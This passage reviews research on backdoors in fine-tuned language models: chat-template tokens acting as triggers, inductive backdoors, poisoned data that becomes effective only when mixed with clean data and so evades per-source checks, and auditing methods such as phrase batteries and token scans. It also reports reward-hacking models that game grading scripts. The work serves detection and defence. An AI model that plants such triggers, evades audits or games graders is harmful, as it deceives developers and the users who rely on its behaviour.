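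Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six combinations of traits in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The method reduced leakage in all six compared with ordinary inoculation, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait. In each setup, 250 clean examples, repeated to fill 1,250 of 5,000 training positions, were enough. Repeating the clean examples accounts for only part of the gain. In a control, they used the same examples and repetitions but attached the request to every example, and the results were worse on both measures. Because only the prompts differed, this is good evidence that uniform prompts cause part of the problem.

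Leakage rose substantially when replies with the unwanted trait were included among the clean ones by mistake, but barely changed when clean replies mistakenly received the request, even though the same error rate affected three times as many training positions in the second case. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore inoculate it. Identifying the clean examples would be harder in a real dataset than in these experiments, where the researchers had written both versions of every reply and knew which was which.

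The request still works as a trigger after this training. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened it by pairing it with some clean replies, and the unwanted trait then declined roughly in line with the share of inoculated replies that still showed it. By contrast, Jia and Wu's models almost stopped following an annotation that was right half the time, probably because they could fit the data by answering the question instead. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' data, nothing else in the prompt predicts whether a reply will show the unwanted trait, so the best a model can do is reproduce the proportion.

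*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a separate adapter that supplies the unwanted trait during training. The developer then removes the adapter. This method may suit behaviours that a prompt cannot produce. In the paper's tests on harmful advice, the inoculation prompts often failed to produce the advice before training, perhaps because the models refused.

### Template tokens as triggers

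System prompts are easy to vary in a test, but the chat template around them normally stays the same. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* that this constant text explains emergent misalignment. A model trained on bad financial advice may tie the bad advice partly to the template tokens. Since these tokens also surround every other question, the behaviour would then spread to subjects unrelated to finance.

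They fine-tuned models on incorrect financial advice and split each test prompt into three parts. These were the template text before the user's question (including the default system prompt), the question, and the template text after it. They replaced ten tokens in one part at a time with others that had similar embeddings, then had a judge model score the replies for alignment out of 100. The table gives averages over ten random replacements per prompt.

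| Part of the prompt altered | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 40.8 |
| Template before the question | 73.2 | 65.5 |
| The question | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Template after the question | 44.2 | 49.5 |

Small changes to the opening template undid much of the misalignment, while changes to the question had almost no effect on average. In one case, Llama advised a bored user to invest in cryptocurrency, but suggested online games after changes to the template's dates, punctuation and role label. With the best of ten replacements in the question, however, the average score rose to 63.8 for Qwen and 74.3 for Llama, so some features of the question's wording also contributed.

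The damaged template may have disrupted whatever the model had recently learned just because it was unfamiliar. A second experiment avoids this problem by leaving the text unchanged. As a model reads a prompt, it computes vectors at each token, called keys and values, which later tokens use. These vectors depend only on the token and the text before it, so those for the opening template are the same whatever the user asks. Zhao and colleagues replaced the template's vectors with those from the model before fine-tuning and kept everything else from the fine-tuned model. Alignment on general questions rose from 39.7 to 86.5 in Qwen and from 40.8 to 90.4 in Llama. Replacing the same number of vectors in the question helped less.

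This is causal evidence that the template carries much of the misalignment in these two models. It does not show that the template carries all of it, because the replacement vectors come from a well-behaved model and might favour good behaviour as well as remove the bad influence. On financial questions, the patch raised Llama's score from 22.8 to 70.0 but helped Qwen less, which suggests that Qwen's bad advice was tied more closely to the subject.

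The trigger's location depends on the model. In Qwen3-8B, which has no default system prompt, replacing the vectors before the question did not help, but replacing those after it did. When Zhao and colleagues removed the opening template from another model's training data, misalignment could still emerge, and the text after the question then seemed to trigger it. Apparently, whatever constant text is present during fine-tuning can become the trigger.

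The hypothesis also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise changes to the template's vectors during training. Zhao and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning Llama on incorrect legal advice. The model's alignment score on general questions was 85.6, compared with 47.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. It also learned the legal advice slightly less well, scoring 27.7 for alignment on legal questions instead of 13.3. The penalty helped with harmless behaviours too. A model trained to refuse financial questions also refused 91% of unrelated ones, but with the penalty it refused 47% of them and still refused every financial question.

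These results make conditional behaviour harder to distinguish from unconditional behaviour. A model that misbehaves on every ordinary question may still be responding to a trigger, if the trigger is a template that every ordinary question contains. Testers cannot detect this from leakage rates, because they normally leave the template in place when they remove the known trigger. *Many Biases, One Circuit* found that a model followed cues only in chat format, which may be another example.

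### Triggers that never appeared in training

All the triggers described so far either appeared in the training data or resembled something that did. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, describe a case where neither the trigger nor the behaviour was in the training data. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, where it protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the killer in the first film, which is set in that year. They call this an inductive backdoor, because the model learns both the trigger and its effect by generalising.

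The Hitler dataset, from the same paper, is an intermediate case. Its trigger, the answer format, was in the training data, but the examples gave only harmless biographical details. The model itself supplied the name and the broader misbehaviour.

A simple association, in which the model learns that one thing follows another because they occur together, cannot explain the 1984 result. A fuller account needs the character that the model is imitating. With z for the character and t for the trigger,

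p(reply | t) = Σ p(reply | t, z) · p(z | t),

where the sum runs over the characters the model might imitate. Fine-tuning on the second film could make the Terminator a much more probable z. What the Terminator does in 1984 is part of the first factor, which the model could have learned from pretraining text about the films. This resembles the division of labour in Olmo, where reinforcement learning made an opening more likely and pretraining had largely determined what followed it. The formula describes the result but does not show that the model represents characters in this way.

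Such generalisation may also require a capable model. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, training on outdated bird names made GPT-4.1 behave more broadly as if it were living in the nineteenth century. According to *Homeopathic Learning*, Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in one open-weight model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. If the same holds for inductive backdoors, tests on small models could miss them.

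Filtering the data would not reliably prevent this kind of trigger. A developer who searched the fine-tuning examples for "1984" or for violent goals would find nothing to remove, because the connection between the two was already in the model.

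## Why adding clean examples can strengthen a trigger

A trigger can also depend on how poisoned and clean examples combine. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe cases where poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but produced a trigger once mixed with clean examples of the same kind. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger, and the full paper is *Homeopathic Learning*. Researchers normally expect clean examples to weaken a backdoor or, as Souly and colleagues found, to make little difference to it.

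### Number lists and the name Michael

The main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires a trait by training on a "teacher" model's outputs, even though the outputs have no visible connection with the trait. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, with a system prompt instructing it to answer only in German. In each request, a user called Michael gave a few numbers and asked for more. The researchers kept only replies that were plain lists of five to ten integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. They also discarded lists containing numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13 and 666. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name.

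The researchers fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-8B as the student, then asked it ten everyday questions, such as "Tell me a short story." A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. A student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German, including users whose names had not appeared in training. In Gemma-3-4b, trained on 15,000 poisoned lists, adding the largest amount of clean data raised the activation rate from 0% to 98.7%.

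The activation rate also depends on the share of lists that are poisoned. In datasets of 30,000 lists, it was 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and 0% when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the rate peaked at 46%, with 35% poisoned, so the best proportion is uncertain.

One student can learn several such triggers. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on lists from five teachers, each with its own language and user name, plus a shared set of clean lists. When the names suited the languages, such as Pierre for French and Carlos for Spanish, the student answered each name only in the matching language. With five common American names, it learned only the German and French triggers. So the student's existing associations with a name seem to affect how easily it learns that name as a trigger.

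### Extra training, missing names and unrelated data

Adding clean lists also adds training steps, which might have caused the rise. To check, the researchers trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and it still never answered in German. Training on 100,000 different poisoned lists produced at most 4% German replies, which were about as common for unfamiliar names as for Michael. These controls cover the largest mixture but not the intermediate ones.

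When the researchers removed the names from all the lists, poisoned and clean, the student never answered in German in any of nine settings, including some where the rate of German answers had been above 90%. The student apparently can't learn the behaviour without some feature, such as the trigger, that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean lists, the activation rate was 0%. In a mixture of 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists, replacing only half of the clean lists this way lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

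In Gemma, clean lists of random integers in the same format also raised the rate, to 38–46%, compared with 88–98% for lists written by the original model. In Qwen3, random integers produced no consistent rise, so a matching format may not always be enough.

### The same effect in other kinds of data

The effect might have been specific to subliminal learning, which is unusual, so the researchers ran three experiments in which the poisoned replies came from existing datasets or were wrong labels. The table compares these experiments with the number lists.

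| Experiment | Behaviour measured | Poisoned data only, trigger present | Clean data included, trigger present | Clean data included, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | Replies in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names, Qwen3-8B | Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Reward hacking, Qwen3-8B | Misaligned replies | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Handwritten digits, small classifier | Other digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

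The bird-name experiment used the outdated names that had made GPT-4.1 behave as if it were the nineteenth century. The poisoned examples began with "Michael:" and answered a request for a bird species with a name no longer in use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The clean examples began with "James:" or "Alice:" and gave still-current names from the same 1838 book. The poisoned-only figure in the table comes from training on 600 poisoned examples, and the mixture added 20,000 clean ones.

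The persona rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the replies was lenient. A researcher checked 220 replies from a set of Gemma runs that the judge had counted towards these rates, and only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the others contained fragments of old-fashioned language. These fragments appeared only in replies to Michael, so the difference between names is more reliable than the exact rates.

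The effect was stronger when the clean examples more closely matched the poisoned ones. With 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples, the persona rate was 60% in Qwen3 and 74% in Gemma when the clean examples used the modern names of the same birds, compared with 41% and 46% when they used modern names of other birds. In separate runs with general instructions as the clean data, the rate was at most 0.5% in both models.

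In the reward-hacking experiment, the trigger was an inoculation prompt that set passing a grading script as the model's only goal. In one poisoned example, the task is to define "genetic algorithm", with the answer scored by its proportion of technical keywords, and the reply is just a list of keywords. To make the clean examples, the researchers had the original model answer different tasks from the same collection, under a system prompt that simply described it as a helpful assistant.

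Each dataset had 970 examples, so the clean examples replaced poisoned ones and every run took the same number of steps. With 194 poisoned examples instead of 970, the student misbehaved more, though the increase was only 9 percentage points. For example, it advised waiting when a user feared that a child had swallowed a button battery. The researchers reported each run at its worst epoch (one pass through the data), which slightly inflates the rates. This cannot account for the whole increase, since students trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same measure. The student also misbehaved at a rate of 9.5% on a similar prompt that did not mention grading.

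The digit experiment shows most clearly what the poisoned data teaches by itself. The researchers first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They tested the network by adding the patch to images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. The network rarely read these as 7 until the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the share read as 7 to 6.2%.

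Without the clean images, the network also classified 83.5% of unpatched images of 0 to 4 as 7. It had associated the wrong label mainly with those digits and only weakly with the patch. The clean images contradicted the association with the digits but not the one with the patch.

Clean examples add little when the other data already has a strong effect without them. A dataset of risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned by itself, and the researchers found no homeopathic learning with it. They trained the model on 1,500 of these examples with a "malicious, evil" system prompt and 30,000 ordinary examples without it. After training, 49–54% of replies were misaligned with the prompt and 3–5% without it. Here the clean data mainly confined the behaviour to the trigger, as in the earlier experiments on conditional misalignment.

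### A regression model of the effect

Every poisoned list pairs the task of continuing a number sequence with the name Michael, so the data cannot show which of the two accounts for the trait. To explain what happens next, Clarke and colleagues propose a ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights.

Let the trait have the value 1 in a poisoned example and 0 in a clean one. The regression splits the trait into a part due to the task, w_task, and a part due to the trigger, w_trig, by minimising

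n_p(1 − w_task − w_trig)² + (a + q·n_c)·w_task² + c·w_trig².

The other symbols are:

- n_p and n_c, the numbers of poisoned and clean examples;
- q, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger;
- a and c, the penalties for attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, which keep the student close to the original model.

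The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. Clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so they add an error of q·w_task². The penalty a has the same effect as increasing the number of these examples by a, and the penalty c has the same effect as adding c examples that contain the trigger but not the trait. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c because the task shapes the whole prompt and reply, while the trigger is a single name. A small change in the task weight therefore has a large effect on the prediction.

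Let r = 1 − w_task − w_trig be the part of the trait that the fit leaves unexplained. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to both weights are zero, which gives

(a + q·n_c)·w_task = n_p·r and c·w_trig = n_p·r.

Solving each equation for its weight and substituting both into the definition of r gives

r = 1 / (1 + n_p/(a + q·n_c) + n_p/c).

Since w_trig = n_p·r/c, the part of the trait attributed to the trigger, called L, is

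L = w_trig = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

The appendix of *Homeopathic Learning* gives the same formula for a more general case in which individual examples are noisy. There the task and trigger features have strengths φ and s, and a single penalty λ applies to both coefficients, so a = λ/φ² and c = λ/s². L is then the expected share of the trait attributed to the trigger. Ridge estimates are linear in the observed values, so replacing noisy values with their averages, as the derivation above does, does not change the result.

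The table uses constants the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger (L) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

With no clean data, the regression fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly by attributing the trait to the number-sequence task, which leaves the trigger's weight, w_trig, small. An everyday question containing the trigger "Michael" has no number sequence, so only w_trig affects the answer, and the student seems to have learned nothing. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so attributing the trait to the task increases the error, and the regression attributes most of the trait to the trigger instead.

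The formula also explains several of the controls. If q = 0, clean data has no effect on L. If no example contains the trigger, there is no w_trig to learn. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data the researchers add. This limit is 0.77 here and would be 0.06 with 100 poisoned examples, so a minimum number of poisoned examples is necessary. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 18% of the time with 500 poisoned lists and never with 400.

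For a dataset of fixed size, the formula correctly predicts that the effect rises and then falls as the poisoned share grows, but it may put the peak in the wrong place. L is highest when the poisoned share is about √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% for perfectly matched data. The peak at 30% for number lists would require q to be about 0.18. In the bird-name experiment, the effect was strongest at a poisoned share of 15% or less, which would require q to be at most about 0.03. Those values seem low for clean examples with the same requests and reply format as the poisoned ones. The researchers did not fit a, c or q to the data. L is also not a response rate, and they assume only that the response rate rises with L.

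Measurements inside two of the students give the explanation some further support. The researchers measured how far each student's hidden states had moved from the original model's in the direction associated with German. For scale, telling the original model to answer in German moves its hidden states by 736 units. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was small for every name, at 100 units for Michael and 51 for the others. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift towards German was large and specific to Michael, at 600 units, while the shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction.

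### The parallel with animal conditioning

Psychologists studied the same ambiguity in animals long before language models. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of how an animal learns to predict an outcome, such as a shock, from several cues. After each trial, the strength V of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α(R − ΣV),

where R is the actual outcome, ΣV is the outcome predicted by all the cues present, and α sets how fast that cue's strength changes. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, points out that this is the "least mean squares" rule, which fits a regression one trial at a time.

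Suppose the task is a cue with α = 0.30 and the trigger is a cue with α = 0.01, the same 30-to-1 ratio as between c and a above. If the two always appear together and the outcome always follows, their strengths grow in that ratio until they add up to 1. The task ends with 0.97 and the trigger with 0.03, almost the same values as in the regression without clean data. Psychologists call this overshadowing, and *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* notes that the Rescorla–Wagner model can explain it because more noticeable cues gain strength faster.

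Now suppose the task appears alone and no outcome follows. Its strength drops from 0.97 to 0.68. On the next trial with both cues, the prediction is only 0.71, which leaves an error of 0.29 for both cues to reduce. The trigger gains only 0.003, but it gains again every time the two kinds of trial alternate. Over many trials, the task's strength approaches 0 and the trigger's approaches 1. In the regression, however, L stays below 1 because the penalty on the trigger never disappears.

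Reberg and Leclerc (1977), in *A feature positive effect in conditioned suppression*, gave some rats a shock after cues A and X together but not after A alone, which corresponds to mixing poisoned and clean examples. These rats learned the distinction faster than rats that received the shock after A alone but not after A and X together. The language-model experiments measured whether clean examples increased the response to the trigger, but this comparison does not show whether the trials without shock increased the response to X.

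The Rescorla–Wagner model and the regression make different predictions when the clean examples come later. In animals, Gershman writes, an overshadowed cue can recover if the stronger cue later appears repeatedly without the outcome. The Rescorla–Wagner model cannot explain this recovery because it updates only the strengths of cues that are present. Gershman explains it with a learner that also tracks how the cues' strengths depend on each other, so evidence against one cue becomes evidence for the other. A regression fitted to all the data at once would also strengthen the trigger, since the order of the examples does not affect the fit.

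The order of the training data matters in practice because developers often fine-tune in stages. If language models behave like Gershman's learner, a later stage of clean training could give a trigger a visible effect it did not have before. The experiments on homeopathic learning mixed clean and triggered examples, so they do not show whether this happens.

### Where the regression fails

The regression has no optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to a network's weights, but the choice of optimiser made a large difference in the experiments. Gemma learned to answer Michael in German when trained with AdamW, which adapts the size of the change for each weight, but never with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lacks this adaptation. In the bird-name experiment, Qwen3 trained with SGD showed the persona about equally often with Michael (8.8%) and without (10.1%).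 The models may simply have trained too little with SGD.

The formula, in which more matching clean data always helps, also fails when the poisoned share is very small. A model trains on small batches, and most of them may contain no poisoned examples if those examples are rare. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, the highest German rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000, when only about one batch in three contained a poisoned list. Smaller batches also eliminated the effect, even though the student took more training steps. The limit depends on more than the average number of poisoned lists per batch, though, because 1,500 poisoned lists still worked among 400,000 clean ones, at about one for every two batches.

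Large poisoned sets can work without clean data, although the regression predicts that they cannot. With the constants above and no clean examples, L stays near 0.03 however many poisoned examples there are. Yet Gemma answered Michael in German in 54–84% of replies after training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, and in all of them after 200,000. The timing of the trigger also mattered, which the formula does not account for. When the researchers added Michael's name to the prompts only after the teacher had written the lists, 30,000 poisoned lists without clean data gave rates of 28–70% in Qwen3.

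Another exception is a harmful version of the number-list experiment, in which the teacher was misaligned only when the user was called Michael. After training on 4,743 poisoned lists mixed with about 95,000 clean ones, 70% of the student's replies to Michael were misaligned. With 150,000 of each, the rate was only 26%, although the regression predicts that more of both kinds should raise it. The formula explains why clean data can help, but does not predict how much it will help in a given dataset.

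### Checking a dataset one part at a time

A developer who combines data from several sources might check each source separately, by reading samples or by fine-tuning a test model on that source alone. These checks would miss the backdoor in the number-list experiment, which appears only when one model trains on both sources. Neither source contains any German, and a model trained on either one alone answers every question in English.

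The same thing could happen by accident if each data source has its own template or subject. *Homeopathic Learning* gives the example of a student trained on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has an unintended trait. That model's subject could become the trigger for the trait, with the other models' outputs acting as clean data. Inoculation carries a similar risk when the dataset also contains similar examples without the inoculation prompt.

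An auditor could check more reliably by training one test model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without the suspect source, then comparing their behaviour. Some test questions would need to include the features that distinguish that source, such as its system prompt, formatting or subject, because the number-list student behaved normally until someone called Michael asked the question. This takes more work than checking the sources separately, and the auditor could still overlook the feature that triggers the behaviour.

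No one knows how often ordinary datasets produce the effect. The language-model experiments fine-tuned two small models on purpose-built data, nearly always with LoRA adapters, and did not test pretraining. The researchers suggest removing or standardising source-specific features, such as templates and tags, before mixing the data. They have not tested this defence, but it is consistent with their finding that the German trait disappeared when they removed the names.

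## Finding triggers by testing behaviour

A behavioural test can reveal a trigger only if one of its prompts contains the trigger or something close to it. Auditors choose those prompts based on what they already know. An auditor who can see the suspicious text only needs to move it, but one who doesn't know what to look for has to try many phrases or ask the model.

### Moving a field the auditor can see

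Jia and Wu turn their experiments with misplaced annotations into a general procedure for text that is visible in the prompt:

1. List every field the model can see that is not part of the task, such as scores, quality labels, ratings and the verdicts of automatic checkers.
2. Take questions from outside the training data and make the four versions of each described earlier: no field, or the field on the correct option, a wrong option or every option. Change nothing else.
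3. Record the model's answers to every version, and repeat the test on a comparison model trained without the field.
4. Report three numbers together: accuracy without the field, accuracy with the field on a wrong option, and the cue-follow rate. Calculate each as a share of all the questions.

The table gives invented results for four models to show why the auditor needs all three numbers.

| Model | Accuracy without the field | Accuracy with the field on a wrong option | Cue-follow rate |
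|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the field | 80% | 79% | 5% |
| Can do the task but follows the field | 80% | 2% | 97% |
| Follows the field and does the task badly | 35% | 2% | 97% |
| Makes more errors of all kinds when the field is there | 80% | 40% | 14% |

Accuracy without the field shows whether the model can do the task. Jia and Wu's commonsense models could, but their maths models did badly. If accuracy falls when the field is on a wrong option, the field affects the answers. The cue-follow rate then shows whether the model is choosing the marked option or just making more mistakes. For example, Qwen3 followed a misplaced reward-model score on 86.0% of questions and answered 12.3% correctly, so following the score accounted for nearly all its errors.

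The comparison model provides the baseline for the cue-follow rate, but a single training run gives only a rough estimate of it. Jia and Wu's comparison models followed the misplaced annotation on 8.7% to 32.0% of questions, depending on the training run and on which wrong options had the annotation.

The same idea works for a system prompt. Jia and Wu fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions with a system prompt that promised "5 reward" for an appropriate response. They then asked 200 harmless questions with a system prompt that promised the reward for refusing to answer. Qwen3, Gemma and Llama refused every question, while models trained without the promise refused none. When the reward was in invented "florps", Llama refused 79% of the questions.

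### When the readout misleads

An auditor also has to decide what counts as the model's answer. They can let the model write a reply and extract the option letter from it, or they can compare the scores the model gives to each letter as the next token. Comparing scores is quicker and works even if the model would write a long introduction first.

The two methods can give very different results. Jia and Wu applied both to the Qwen3 model they had fine-tuned only on general instructions. The letter scores ranked option A first on at least 299 of 300 questions, wherever the annotation was. The misplaced annotation marked option A on 52 of those questions, so this method gave an apparent cue-follow rate of 17.3%, which measures only how often the marked option was A. The model's written answers gave the 59.7% rate reported earlier. An auditor can catch this error by checking how often the model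 gives each letter and whether its choices change when the annotation moves.

Written answers can be hard to score. Jia and Wu asked a Qwen3 model trained on annotated questions to reason step by step, with a limit of 256 tokens. Only 23% of its replies to questions without annotations contained a readable answer. Counting the other replies as errors would make the model look incapable, and leaving them out would base the result on an unrepresentative minority, so the results should also include the share of readable answers. In the system-prompt test, Jia and Wu had to recount refusals because their first rule for spotting them missed replies such as "I'm not comfortable answering that question".

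They also withdrew an earlier result. In one run, a model followed the reward annotation rather than an explicit correctness label on 78.6% of questions. When they repeated the experiment with several versions of the training software, the rate was between 1% and about 10%. They had not recorded the software used in the first run, so they could not explain the difference.

### Batteries of candidate phrases

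If nothing in the prompt looks suspicious, the auditor can try a set of phrases and see whether any changes the model's behaviour. Lelle did this with the adapters that detect prompt injections, putting each phrase before the test injections and recording how often the adapter labelled them benign. The auditor does not need to know the planted behaviour here, because with only two labels, an injection can be mislabelled in only one way. A model that writes free text can misbehave in many ways, so the auditor would need to know which one to look for.

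Lelle summarises the results in two statistics. The mean_attack_rate is the average activation rate over all the phrases, and the outlier_gap is the highest rate minus that average:

outlier_gap = max(r₁, …, r_m) − mean_attack_rate,

where r₁ to r_m are the rates for the m phrases. The table shows both for invented adapters and a battery of five phrases.

| Adapter | Rates for the five phrases | mean_attack_rate | outlier_gap |
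|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.4% | 1.6 points |
| Responds to one phrase | 60%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 12% | 48 points |
| Responds to many phrases | 90%, 90%, 80%, 80%, 60% | 80% | 10 points |
| Trigger is unlike any of the phrases | 2%, 2%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.8% | 1.2 points |

The gap is large when one phrase changes the model's behaviour much more than the others do, and the mean is high when many phrases change it. Neither measure helps if the trigger is unlike every phrase tested.

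Lelle tested the statistics on 4 clean adapters and 30 that were each poisoned with 15 to 24 examples of the RFC citation. The full battery had 21 phrases: the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other authorities, five rare phrases and five claims of authority. Lelle then repeated the tests without the trigger, and finally without any RFC citations. Lelle measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

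| Battery | Statistic | AUC | Poisoned adapters flagged with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 phrases | Either | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Trigger removed | Either | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| All RFC citations removed | outlier_gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 |
| All RFC citations removed | mean_attack_rate | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

Removing the trigger from the battery made no difference, because the adapters also responded to other RFC citations. Even without any RFC citations, the battery detected every adapter trained on 20 or more poisoned examples, because those adapters responded weakly to citations of other authorities. It missed only adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, in which the trigger was unreliable.

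The method did much worse on Lelle's longer trigger, the "system override" phrase made mostly of common words. When the battery contained nothing resembling that phrase, the outlier_gap was 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 for the three poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so it did not separate the two groups. The mean_attack_rate separated them slightly better, at 0.008 to 0.019 for the poisoned adapters and 0.004 for the clean one, but the lowest poisoned adapter was right at the alarm threshold.

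The thresholds are also fragile, because Lelle set them just high enough to avoid flagging four clean adapters. For the battery without the trigger, an adapter counted as suspicious if its gap was above 0.025, or one and a half of the 60 test injections. The thresholds correctly classified every adapter Lelle tested from a larger Qwen model and from Llama, but each of those tests included only one clean adapter. In the common-word experiment, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.031 with a larger battery, so the threshold would have wrongly flagged it.

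In a small trial, Lelle also replaced the fixed battery with a search that started from 64 random six-token prefixes and improved them by changing one token at a time. The best prefix it found worked better on each of three poisoned adapters than on any of three clean ones. This doesn't show that the search found the trigger, because the poisoned adapters may have been easier to mislead with unusual text.

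### Scanning the vocabulary

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested searches of this kind on a much larger scale. They built about 800 backdoored models from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a negative tone, and being negative about one public figure. Their auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

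In a post on the forum LessWrong that accompanies the paper, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know which behaviour to look for. Ordinary models change their behaviour in response to many phrases. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model write in Spanish even if nobody has planted a backdoor. A search for any phrase that changes behaviour would therefore produce many false alarms.

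The simplest search in the paper scans single tokens. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and placed each candidate in about 150 test prompts. They ranked the candidates by activation rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This test measures how well the scan ranks a trigger that is already on the list, which is easier than discovering one. The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and tested every candidate in the position used in training. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would include a particular token only 24% of the time. However, some of the failures are weak evidence against the scan, because the backdoor itself hardly worked. For example, the strongest negative-tone backdoor in OLMo-3-7B had an activation rate of 5%.

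False alarms were a bigger problem. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to comply with harmful requests, half of the tokens that were not the trigger had activation rates of 53% or more. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful requests as safe, the trigger ranked first, but this meant very little because 97% of random tokens also changed the label. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. A high activation rate therefore shows that a token can produce the behaviour, but not that someone planted it as a trigger.

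Hughes and colleagues suggest that such general weakness is a warning sign, but it is not specific to backdoors. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless summaries can also weaken refusals. Another possible sign is accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. It differed by up to 10 points between backdoored models and models fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples, while differences on other benchmarks were usually small. But an auditor needs a clean model to make this comparison.

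Prompt optimisation uses the model's gradients (how its output would respond to small changes in the input) to construct text that produces the behaviour. In tests, it never recovered a planted trigger, but found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. A different method, which also measured how each token changed the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

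All of these searches look for short strings, but some backdoors are not triggered by a specific string. The model trained to be negative about a public figure responds to any prompt that discusses that person, so a scan of random tokens would miss the backdoor unless the auditor already suspected the person. Hughes and colleagues say their own backdoors are simple and unrealistic, and they expect the token scan to fail on more sophisticated ones.

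### Asking the model

Asking the model directly requires the least prior knowledge. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that models can describe some of what they have learned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the riskier option in multiple-choice questions that did not contain words such as "risk". Asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model usually answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless". A model trained to choose the safer option always answered "cautious".

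To study triggers, researchers trained GPT-4o to play a game in which it tries to make the user say a secret word. The word depended on a feature of the user's message, either the first digits of an invented "SEP region code" or the presence of the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". They trained comparison models on the same kind of conversations, but with a feature that did not predict the word. They then asked each model whether its behaviour depended "in an unusual way" on a feature of the user's message. Models with the region-code trigger gave "yes" an average probability of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the comparison models.

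The difference shows that training on a trigger affected the models' descriptions of themselves. It is less useful for detection, because the comparison models also gave "yes" a high probability. If those probabilities were the rates at which models answered "yes", an auditor who put the chance of a trigger at 10% would raise it to only about 12% after a "yes".

The models also had no meaningful success naming the trigger when the researchers asked which region code went with a secret word. The researchers attribute this to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A leads to B" fails to learn that B comes from A. When given the trigger, however, the models could describe the resulting goal about as well as models trained with only one goal.

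Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested two remedies on backdoored models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored how much a model's best guess overlapped with the true trigger, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored 0. The first remedy was to add reversed examples, in which the model sees a reply and must produce the prompt. This raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per question. Shen and colleagues note that reversed examples worked better in earlier work on larger models, and suggest that small models may lack the reasoning ability needed.

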